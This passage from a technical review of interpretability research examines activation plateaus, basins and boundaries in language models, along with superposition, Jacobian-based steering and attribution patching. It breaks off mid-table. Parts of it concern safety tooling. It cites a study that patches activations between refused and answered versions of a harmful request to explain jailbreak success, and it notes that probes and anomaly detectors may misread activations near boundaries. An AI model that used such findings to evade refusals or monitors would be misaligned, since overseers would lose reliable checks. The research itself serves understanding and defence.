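If plateaus result from what a model has learned about text, they should surround activations that come from text rather than arbitrary points. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) describe an early test of this on GPT-2 small in their post *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated activations near the start of the model in random directions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new token probabilities. Around real activations, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately around random vectors with the same mean and covariance. They warn that there may be trivial explanations, since a model could behave oddly around unfamiliar activations for many reasons.

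Finlayson and colleagues examined this difference in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their circular probe moves an activation x around a circle centred on zero:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to x, and θ is the angle from x. At 0 degrees the point is x itself, at 90 degrees it has no component along x, and at 180 degrees it is −x. Its length stays the same at every angle. An earlier attempt used straight lines, but these led to very long activations. Some models' layers add almost the same vector to such activations regardless of their direction.

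They pass every point of the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, which gives a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed ‖dη/dθ‖ is the distance the output moves per unit of angle. A block that left every activation unchanged would give a constant speed of ‖x‖, so variations in speed show where the layers stretch or compress the circle. A low-speed region surrounded by faster ones is a basin, and its points end up closer together relative to those outside.

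Natural activations lay in such basins, with the fastest points about 90 degrees away on either side. Synthetic activations also had basins, so finding one is weaker evidence than it sounds. Over a single layer, the speed profiles of natural and synthetic activations did not differ significantly.

The difference between natural and synthetic activations appeared after several layers, on circles that pass through two activations. The synthetic activations were either sampled from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations, or made by shuffling each entry separately among natural activations. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, called a velocity barrier. Two synthetic activations usually shared one basin with no barrier between them. The layers therefore push natural activations apart into separate regions, but not random ones with matching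 statistics.

To measure the difference, they took 128 new pairs of natural activations, along with synthetic pairs, and scored each pair by the height of the barrier between its two activations. Pairs in the same basin scored zero. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, with 0.5 being chance.

| Model | AUROC against shuffled pairs | AUROC against Gaussian pairs |
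|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |

These scores show that barriers are common between natural activations and rare between synthetic ones. Because the pairs were random, the scores don't show that a barrier always separates natural activations with different meanings. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated pattern for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a continuous surface.

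The barriers have some connection to behaviour. The paper also reports separate basins for refusing and complying, and for different languages, and moving an activation from one basin to another changed the model's response to match. A separate test, based on how much layers lengthen an activation, distinguishes individual natural activations from synthetic ones.

### Three explanations

The name "error-correcting basins" implies an explanation based on the theory of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each active feature then causes small false readings on others, known as interference. If these false readings started at 0.01 and tripled at every layer, they would reach 2.4 after five layers, more than the reading of 1 that marks a feature as present. If a correction step divided them by ten after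 every layer, they would never exceed 0.03.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such correction is possible when features are either on or off and only a few are on at once. For up to roughly d^1.5 features in d dimensions, a single MLP layer can return the same features with much less interference, provided the interference starts small enough. By alternating correction layers with computing layers, a network can carry out long computations on far more features than it has dimensions. A correction layer like this would produce plateaus, because it removes small disturbances and lets through those large enough to resemble a real feature.

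The theory shows that a network could work this way, not that trained language models do. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only "weak evidence" for error correction, and they note that real features may be continuous or not sparse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction, that models resist perturbations less along feature directions than along mixtures of them, and found such a difference.

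*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that synthetic activations did not have plateaus like those around real activations. The synthetic activations were sums of candidate features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of such features. This result fits the theory poorly, because if an activation is just a sum of a few features, an artificial sum should also have a plateau around it. The autoencoder may have found the wrong features, or real features may occur only in certain combinations.

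*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of correction that is easy to confuse with this one. The paper compares the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones). The pattern emerges during training, but GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without it, so it can't be what creates plateaus in general. It also acts on content that the model itself has written, whereas the superposition theory concerns interference.

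A second explanation, learned robustness, doesn't require superposition. Training rewards a model for giving similar predictions when inputs differ in unimportant ways, which could flatten its response around ordinary activations and leave the steep changes in the gaps between them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a related change during the training of Pythia 1.4B. The model's resistance to adversarial perturbations grew together with a few extremely large activation entries and with "region migration", in which the boundaries between polytopes move away from the data. The evidence is only that these changes coincided in one model. Error correction would also develop during training and make a model more robust, so the result supports learned robustness but isn't evidence against error correction.

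The third explanation, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise, is that natural activations may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that later layers may map small departures from the surface back onto it. Small movements off the surface would then have little effect on the model's output, but movements along it would still change the output. If the surface is curved, a straight line between two distant activations leaves it and meets it again elsewhere, which could by itself produce a flat stretch, a rapid change and another flat stretch.

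*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides direct evidence for this in some tasks. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days formed a loop in the right order. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the loop or straight across it. Along the loop, the model's answer shifted gradually through the days in between. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

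Distances show the same contrast. The table gives the correlation between two distances: the distance between two answers in activation space, and the distance between the model's output distributions along the fitted curve in output space.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
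| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A steep boundary on the straight line between two activations therefore doesn't prove that every route between them is steep. But days, months, letters and ages have a natural order, with intermediate values that real prompts can produce. Many pairs in the interpolation experiments have neither. For example, no obvious series of words leads from "very" to "in", and there may be no gradual route between their activations either.

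The three explanations are compatible, since a model could become robust by learning to return disturbed activations to a natural surface, and could do so feature by feature. But they lead to different expectations about where the boundaries lie. If each feature has its own threshold, an engineer could measure that threshold once and reuse it, at least in similar contexts. If the shape of a surface determines the boundaries, the safe distance depends on the starting point and the route. The evidence for the surface explanation is strong but limited to ordered concepts. Learned robustness is the broadest explanation and the hardest to refute, because almost any pattern of flat regions would fit it.

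### From patched tokens to models in use

All the language models in these experiments are dense and have at most 9 billion parameters. Boundaries became steeper as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models also have them but not how steep they would be. In a mixture-of-experts model, an interpolation curve would combine learned slopes with jumps from expert routing, and telling them apart would require much smaller interpolation steps.

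The choice of layer also makes boundaries look sharper than they would be for many methods. Janiak and colleagues patched after the first layer, so the response could steepen through nearly the whole model. When they patched after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still rose markedly near the middle. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers in the middle of Llama after passing activations through only four layers, 16 to 19. Boundaries therefore exist at the depths where steering usually takes place, but they are probably gentler than the first-layer curves suggest.

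Most of the experiments change the activations of only one token. Later layers can still use the unmodified activations of all the other tokens, which may help them restore the original output. Steering often changes every token, which removes this reference and makes the total change larger at the same strength. The flat stretch could then be shorter than in a single-token test. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except a marker for the start of the text. This isolates the feed-forward layers but provides little evidence about how attention to a long conversation would affect the boundaries.

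Finally, real prompts may never produce the activations in the middle of a path. This matters less for steering and latent adversarial training, which deliberately create artificial activations and so depend on how the model responds to them. Probes and anomaly detectors mostly read activations from real prompts, so a steep boundary is a problem for them only if real activations lie close to it on both sides. These experiments mostly compare unrelated prompts and do not measure how often that happens. One could test this directly by looking for pairs of real prompts with nearly identical activations at the monitored layer but clearly different behaviour.

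## Evidence that models respond linearly to small changes

In the interpolation experiments, the steep boundaries usually cover only a short part of the path. Outside them, a model's response might be regular enough to predict from its derivatives. Researchers have tested this by comparing one layer's Jacobians at many activations, and by comparing the predicted effect of a change with the measured effect. Linear predictions are most accurate after the last layer, but they are also useful for small changes in the middle of a model.

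### Jacobians of the same layer

Skifstad and colleagues treat a layer as a function from the last token's activation to the same token's activation one layer later. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed the Jacobian of this function at 50 different activations and compared the results in pairs. A Jacobian can be split into input directions, gains and output directions (its singular value decomposition). A push along the first input direction comes out along the first output direction, multiplied by the first gain. A few large gains dominate, so the comparison keeps only the m largest:

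sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ(U_X Σ_X)‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖_F ‖Σ_X‖_F).

For a Jacobian W, U_W holds the output directions and Σ_W holds the gains. ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. When m = 1, it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two Jacobians' leading output directions.

For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle. Two Llama models and a Qwen model gave similar results. Jacobians from different kinds of text, such as code and Japanese, agreed less than Jacobians from one kind, but they still agreed noticeably.

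A Jacobian computed in advance is therefore a fair guide to the main directions in which a layer will write on a new prompt, though it is least reliable in the middle layers, where steering usually takes place. The score also ignores input directions and overall size, both of which matter for steering. Two Jacobians can score 1 even if they respond to different changes in the input. Multiplying one Jacobian by ten scales the numerator and denominator equally, so a layer that barely responds at one activation and responds strongly at another can get a perfect score.

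### The error bound

A more direct test measures how far a layer's output departs from the linear prediction. From their quadratic limit on this error, ½M‖δ‖², Skifstad and colleagues derive how errors accumulate when a controller steers the model. If δ_k is the deviation from a reference run at layer k, then

‖δ_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_(k,1)‖‖δ_1‖ + Σ_(i<k) ‖Φ_(k,i+1)‖(‖ε_i‖ + ½M_i‖δ_i‖²).

The matrix Φ_(k,i) maps a deviation at layer i to the resulting deviation at layer k when the controller is on. The reference run consists of average activations, and ε_i is the mismatch that arises because a layer does not map one average activation exactly onto the next. If the controller shrinks deviations quickly enough, errors from early layers fade instead of accumulating.

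They estimated M_i by steering random prompts towards sampled reference runs, measuring the linearization error r at each layer, and taking the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖δ‖². In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed below the resulting bound at every layer. The bound became looser on Japanese and adversarial prompts because the linearization error grew, but the controller still tracked its target.

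A maximum over samples can miss a boundary that no sample crossed. On the worked curve, suppose all the samples start at x = 0 and go no further than x = 0.8. The largest estimate of M is then 0.056, which would limit the error at x = 1.2 to 0.04, but the actual error there is 0.98. The test thus supports the bound for deviations like those sampled but doesn't guarantee it for larger ones.

### A controller that uses the Jacobians

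The steering method built on these Jacobians adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering. It works in four steps:

1. At each layer, subtract the average activation on unwanted prompts from the average on wanted ones. The difference has a direction v_k (scaled to length 1) and a length μ_k.
2. Set a target λμ_k for the activation's component along v_k. The user chooses λ, which plays the part of steering strength.
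3. Compute each layer's Jacobian A_k at the wanted average. Working backwards from the last layer, find the gain matrices K_k that minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared interventions.
4. During generation, measure the last token's activation h_k at each layer and add (λμ_k − v_kᵀh_k)K_k v_k to it.

In one dimension, the gain is K = A·S/(S + R), where R is the penalty for intervening and S is the penalty for leaving a deviation to later layers. The Jacobians let the controller plan ahead because a later layer that amplifies deviations raises S, which makes the controller intervene earlier. The fourth step supplies feedback, so if the component is 2 short of its target, the controller adds twice as much as if it were 1 short. Ordinary steering adds the same vector in both cases.

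Skifstad and colleagues tested the controller in five runs, each with 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They also tested a simpler controller with the same targets and feedback but no Jacobians. The perplexity figures come from a separate model, Mistral 7B. Higher perplexity means less natural text.

| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.16% | 8.95 |
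| Gemma-2-2B | Feedback without Jacobians | 0.80% | 11.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Feedback with Jacobians | 0.18% | 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.14% | 6.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | Feedback without Jacobians | 0.66% | 8.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Feedback with Jacobians | 0.12% | 8.35 |

The full controller cut toxicity 23-fold in the first model and 43-fold in the second, but raised perplexity by 37% and 24%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by about one percentage point. An earlier method, Mean-AcT, reduced toxicity to 0.50% on Gemma-2-2B with a perplexity of 8.70, so removing the last few tenths of a percentage point of toxicity raised perplexity substantially.

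These results are only indirect evidence of linearity, because most of the reduction also occurred without Jacobians, and feedback can compensate for a poor model of the system it controls. The Jacobians seem to help mainly when the target is extreme. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B produced toxic text 40% of the time without steering. At λ = 1, the simpler controller reduced this to 2.7% and the full one to 13.2%. At λ = 2, the simpler controller produced incoherent text, while the full one reduced the rate to 3.7% but made the text moderately less varied.

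### Predicted and measured effects of patches

Attribution patching provides a cleaner test of linearity. To estimate the effect of replacing an activation h with h′, it multiplies the difference h′ − h by the gradient of the output at h. One backward pass gives estimates for every component of the model, so researchers use it instead of running each patch separately. Comparing the estimates with the effects of real patches shows how far the linear approximation holds.

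Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for small patches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They use pairs of prompts containing the same harmful request, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. Each patch changes one token's activation in the second prompt along a single direction v, until its component along v matches the first prompt's. The outcome is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the two prompts, and the predicted change is

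(∇KL · v) × ((h′ − h) · v).

Across 28,000 patches in seven layers, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.809. Errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer tested, and predictions were much better by layer 7. A perturbation at layer 3 passes through nearly the whole model, so its effect has more opportunity to become nonlinear.

A correlation of 0.809 means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 65% of the variation. It doesn't show that the predictions are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. The approximation is therefore good enough to rank small patches, as Kumar and Ahuja do, but setting a safety margin would require comparing the predicted sizes with the actual ones.

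In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report much smaller errors for much larger changes. They replace the last token's entire activation with the one from a contrasting prompt, such as a negative film review in place of a positive one. They measure the outcome as the log-odds between the two prompts' expected answers. In thirteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the first-order estimate of the average effect on a task was off by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

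This accuracy is mostly due to depth, because Tanyel and Ayvaz made these patches after the last layer, where only the final normalization and the conversion to logits remain. Log-odds are exactly linear in the normalized activation, so normalization is the only source of curvature. The result shows that this curvature is mild even for a full-size swap, but it is not evidence about steering in the middle layers. The errors were also measured on averages over many prompts, so errors on individual prompts may partly cancel.

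The estimate also uses the gradient halfway between the two activations, which requires knowing both in advance. Let g(t) be the log-odds at a fraction t of the way from one activation to the other. The midpoint estimate is exact if g is quadratic, and otherwise its error is about −g‴/24. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives an error of about g‴/12, which is twice as large and has the opposite sign. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of midpoint error to endpoint error was −0.52. A gently curving response should produce this pattern, while a sharp boundary on the path would be unlikely to.

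Gemma-2-9B needed separate treatment because it passes its logits through 30·tanh(logit/30), which flattens large values. Its typical error was about 6% with this cap and about 3% without it.

Inside the network, the first-order theory was less reliable. In six models with up to 1 billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to change the answer as much as possible when copied from one prompt to another. They then compared the effect of copying each direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Derivatives only roughly predicted where the trained direction's effect would exceed the whole activation's by the most, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. At 4,894 of 18,221 locations, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the first-order maximum. Most of the additional effect passed through attention.

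Other comparisons inside networks are also mixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines attribution patching of the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, where the method performs particularly poorly. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. This fits the results from GPT-2 Large, where plateaus remained without LayerNorm but disappeared when the MLPs could no longer respond.

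The accuracy of first-order estimates can also differ between models on the same task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the curvature of the response to predict where these estimates will fail. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, they are already accurate in GPT-2, but in Pythia-410M the patches are too large for the approximation. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the total error, so measuring those four directly would remove most of it.

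*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports the clearest failure, in a robot-control model called π0.5. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. The method predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. The model produces robot actions instead of text, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it shows that transformer-based systems don't always respond linearly to patches of ordinary size.

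### Exact reconstruction at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports evidence that seems much stronger. For a given prompt, multiplying the input vectors by a set of matrices reproduces the model's final activation with a relative error of about one in a million. The result holds for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

The method treats some of the numbers that the model computed for this prompt as constants: the scale factors in normalization, the attention weights, and the nonlinear part of each MLP gate. Golden calls this detaching them from the gradient. What remains is linear in the input, so

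y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + Jₙ⁺xₙ,

where xᵢ is the input vector of token i and Jᵢ⁺ its "detached Jacobian".

Exact reconstruction of this kind is not the same as local linearity. For f(x) = x·x, holding one factor constant at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x, which correctly returns 9 at that point. At x = 4 it returns 12, while the true value is 16 and the tangent line from x = 3, with slope 6, predicts 15. The detached version, 3x, is thus exact at x = 3 but less accurate than the tangent line nearby. Even a function with a jump can have an exact reconstruction of this kind. If f is 0 below x = 1 and 1 above it, the formula 0.5x gives the correct value at x = 2.

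Golden acknowledges that the detached matrices differ for every prompt and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. The paper also shows that the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input does not reproduce the output. This isn't evidence of curvature, because for RMSNorm, which ignores an activation's length, that product is zero at every input. The detached matrices help describe how a model reached a particular output, but they don't predict what it would do if someone changed an activation.

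### How linear responses and plateaus fit together

The remaining evidence seems to conflict with the plateau experiments, but the two sets of experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Layers crossed | Size of change | Output | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian comparison (Skifstad and colleagues) | One | Infinitesimal | Next activation | At activations from prompts |
| Small patches (Kumar and Ahuja) | About 4 to 28 | One direction, one token | KL divergence | Distance from a boundary unknown |
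| Whole-activation swap (Tanyel and Ayvaz) | None | Full difference between prompts | Log-odds | After all plateaus have formed |
| Interpolation (Janiak and colleagues) | Nearly all | Full difference between prompts | Final activation | Path often crosses a boundary |

A layer can be nearly linear even when the whole model is not. In the earlier example, each layer moves a position t to 3t² − 2t³. If the starting position shifts from 0.40 to 0.60, the first-order prediction of the change after one layer is 0.288 and the actual change is 0.296, an error of under 3%. After five layers, the prediction is 0.25 and the actual change is 0.94. Skifstad and colleagues' controller partly avoids this problem because it measures the activation again at every layer, which someone who adds a vector at one layer and reads the finished text does not do.

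The size of the change matters because a plateau is locally linear. If the output hardly moves, a Jacobian close to zero predicts it correctly, so we would expect good linear predictions around ordinary activations if those activations lie on plateaus. The absolute error on a plateau is small by definition, even where the relative error is enormous. On the worked curve, the prediction at x = 0.8 is wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand, but by only 0.018 in probability.

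The choice of output explains some of the apparent conflict, since log-odds can be linear where the probability switches, as on the worked curve. KL divergence behaves like log-odds when the model gives the target answer little probability, which favours linear predictions. But the choice of output can't explain all of the conflict, because Janiak and colleagues also found plateaus in the difference between two logits when they patched after the first layer. Averaging over many generated texts can also hide switches. Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and churches at once, and football appeared in 14% of stories at λ = 0.5, 61% at λ = 1 and 90% at λ = 2.5. The proportion rises gradually even though each story either contains the topic or doesn't.

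Activations from ordinary prompts probably lie far from most boundaries, since Finlayson and colleagues found them inside basins. Jacobians sampled there can agree well, but their agreement doesn't show how far away the nearest boundary is. Recomputing the Jacobian along the intended path could reveal a nearby boundary, because the MLP Jacobians in GPT-2 Large grow as the activation approaches one. The controller's stored Jacobians don't show this growth. Its feedback would detect a sudden change only at the next layer, and only if the change affected the component it measures.

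## How crowded features interfere and create thresholds

A Jacobian computed on a plateau doesn't show where the plateau ends. The theory of superposition offers an explanation for why it ends at a particular distance. Active features interfere with the readings of other features, so the model needs some kind of threshold to separate real features from interference. A push then has little effect if it stays below the threshold, but making it slightly longer can switch a feature on.

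### The size of the interference

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, show that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. Suppose that each feature i has a direction uᵢ of length 1 and is either on or off. The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features:

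h = Σ uᵢ, over all active i.

To read feature j, one takes the dot product of h with its direction:

uⱼᵀh = (1 if j is active, otherwise 0) + Σ uⱼᵀuᵢ, over all active i other than j.

The final sum is the interference, and we can estimate its size by assuming the directions are random. A direction's squared overlaps with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, or 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. The overlaps with k active features have random signs and partly cancel. The average square of their total is k/d, so the typical total is √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution, which has the same scale.

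With 100 active features, the typical interference is 10/64, or about 0.16. An active feature then reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each give or take 0.16. An inactive feature has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.5. But if the model has 100,000 features, almost all of them are inactive, so about 70 will exceed the threshold at any moment.

| Active features | Typical interference | Threshold | Inactive features that read as active | Active features missed |
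|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 5,500 | 22 |

Four times as many active features double the interference but produce about 80 times as many false readings. Raising the threshold helps, at the price of missing some real features. For large numbers of features, Li and colleagues show that a single, well-chosen threshold reads all n features correctly only if the number of dimensions exceeds about

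k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

In the example, this is about 6,100 dimensions for 100 active features and 27,000 for 400. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee with similar growth. If the directions are suitably spread, reading succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features is up to the order of d/log n.

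The example makes several simplifying assumptions, of which random directions matters least, because no other arrangement would reduce the average interference much. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the known lower limit on the average squared overlap, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which here is only 4% below the 1/d expected for random directions. A trained network can still distribute the interference unevenly. In their small networks, frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference than rare ones.

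The assumption that active features are equally strong matters more. If their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the typical interference rises to 0.18 and the number of false readings at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 70 to about 280. These counts also assume that interference follows a bell curve, and Guo and colleagues warn that this assumption overestimates the rare large values.

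The riskiest assumption is that active features are unrelated. If 33 of them each overlap by +1/64 with the same inactive feature, the overlaps add up to more than 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that when someone can choose which k features are active, the interference can grow in proportion to k instead of √k, and the number of dimensions needed to read features reliably grows roughly with k² instead of k. An adversarial prompt might produce such a combination. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so these numbers only illustrate how interference grows and are not estimates for a real model.

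A threshold of this kind makes the response to a push abrupt on each prompt, but the average response over prompts rises smoothly. Pushing the activation by x along the direction of an inactive feature makes that feature's reading x plus the interference, which differs between prompts. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, a push of 0.3 switches the feature on for 10% of prompts, a push of 0.5 for half of them, and a push of 0.7 for 90%.

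### When a network keeps a feature

Interference has a cost, so a network may do better to ignore some features altogether. Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in small networks that compress a list of features x and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W maps the features into fewer dimensions, and its transpose maps them back. A negative bias b makes the ReLU return zero for small recovered values, so even this simple network can filter out interference with a threshold. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss multiplies each feature's squared error by a number called its importance.

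The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). The last option, called superposition, works perfectly unless both features are active at once.

A short calculation shows why the choice changes abruptly. Let each feature be active with probability p, and let the importance be 1 for the first feature and I for the second. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it superposes the two with b = 0, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6, because errors occur only when both are active. For rare features, p² is much smaller than p, so superposition has the lower loss. With I = 0.1, the two losses are equal at p = 0.16. As p falls below that value, the best network switches from dropping the second feature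 completely to storing it at full strength.

Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, their term for any discontinuous change. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. As the theory predicted, the network dropped the extra feature, gave it a dimension of its own or superposed it, with sharp transitions between the three outcomes. Larger networks also switch between geometric arrangements. Five equally rare features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. If one of them becomes rare enough, the pentagon suddenly collapses into two opposed pairs, and the rare feature no longer has a direction.

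In much larger toy networks, the change is gradual for the set of features as a whole. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of appreciable length and the rest had vectors close to zero. As the width increased, the share of features in the first group rose continuously to 100%. The width at which it reaches 100% grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones joined the first group last.

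These phase changes occur between networks with different training data or widths, so they don't describe what happens when someone changes an activation in a trained network. The direct consequence for steering and probes is that a concept the network has dropped has no direction to push along or read, however clearly a person can define it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings extend to real networks.

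### Why computing requires correction

A network that only stores features can filter out the interference once, at the end, but a language model also has to compute with its features, layer after layer. Li and colleagues' results indicate how much harder this is. Suppose a network must determine, for every pair among the 100,000 features, whether both are active. If it applies a threshold to each feature before combining the results, their formula gives the same 6,100 dimensions as before. If it combines the noisy readings directly, it needs about 19,000.

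Hänni and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an activation can represent a feature. In the weaker one, a flat boundary separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, possibly by a tiny margin. In the stronger one, the value read from the activation is always within a small error ε of 1 if the feature is present and of 0 if it is absent. They prove that the weaker kind may be useless for further computation, because for some pairs of features, no MLP layer of any width makes "both are present" separable by a flat boundary. With the stronger kind, two neurons are enough. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) similarly distinguishes reading features accurately with a linear function, which requires every individual error to be small, from reading them with a threshold, which requires only that the total interference stay below a margin.

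A network therefore has to keep the error small from layer to layer. The correction layers that Hänni and colleagues place between computing layers work as follows:

1. Read every feature from the activation.
2. Add or subtract each reading at a small random set of about √(d/k) neurons.
3. Round the value at each neuron to the nearest whole number.
4. Read each feature back by averaging over its set of neurons.

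The third step does the cleaning. Between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

3·max(0, x − 1/3) − 3·max(0, x − 2/3).

The function returns 0 up to x = 1/3, climbs to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays there. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Repeating it for other whole numbers produces a staircase with flat steps and steep rises, much like the curves in the interpolation experiments.

Correction of this kind responds differently to feature directions than to other directions. Suppose the rounding function acts on each feature's reading directly, without other interference. A push of length 1/3 along one feature's direction reaches the edge of the flat step. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features gives each of them only 71% of the push, so the push must have length 0.47 to reach the edge. A random direction overlaps slightly with all 100,000 features, and the largest overlap is typically about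 0.07, so a random push can have a length of about 5 before any feature leaves its step. A linear layer can't treat the directions differently in this way, because its response to a mixture is the sum of its responses to the parts.

The theorem concerns how capacity grows with width, and this construction would fail at the size of the worked example. Each neuron would read about 156 of the 100,000 features, and their errors would typically add up to about 2, far more than the 1/3 that rounding can correct. A trained network might find a more efficient design, but the proof doesn't provide one. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the complexity of computation in superposition.

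### Testing whether feature directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made the theory's claim about mixtures measurable. They rotate an activation towards a chosen direction and record the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which the change at the second-to-last layer exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest response that both directions can reach. The angle therefore falls well up the steep part of the curve, not at the edge of the flat part.

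Next they rotate the activation towards mixtures of the two directions, cos φ·d₁ + sin φ·d₂, after making d₁ and d₂ perpendicular to each other and to the activation. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the pure directions and α is the angle for a mixture, they fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2. If each axis is measured in units of its own breaking point, that ellipse is a circle, so only the total size of the push matters. As p increases, the circle bulges towards a square. In the limit, pushing along one direction brings the other no closer to its threshold. For a wealth direction and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B, the fit gave p = 2.40, with an average error of 1.2%.

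An exponent of p = 2 can't single out more directions than there are dimensions. The response then depends on dᵀAd, where d is the direction of the push and A is a symmetric matrix. In a plane, the most and least sensitive axes are at right angles, and sensitivity changes steadily between them, so the response can't peak separately at each of three features. In general, A has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are dimensions, which is too few for a model with many more features. Even without superposition, if the features differ in sensitivity, a mixture of two sensitive features gets a stronger response than a less sensitive feature does on its own. If they all have the same sensitivity, the response is the same in every direction.

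The experiment compared three kinds of candidate feature directions with three kinds of control. Each of the 33 contrastive directions was the average difference in activations between at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These directions covered 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, an unsupervised method that searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible, and the third came from a sparse autoencoder. The controls were random directions, averaged differences between unrelated passages, and principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

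| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
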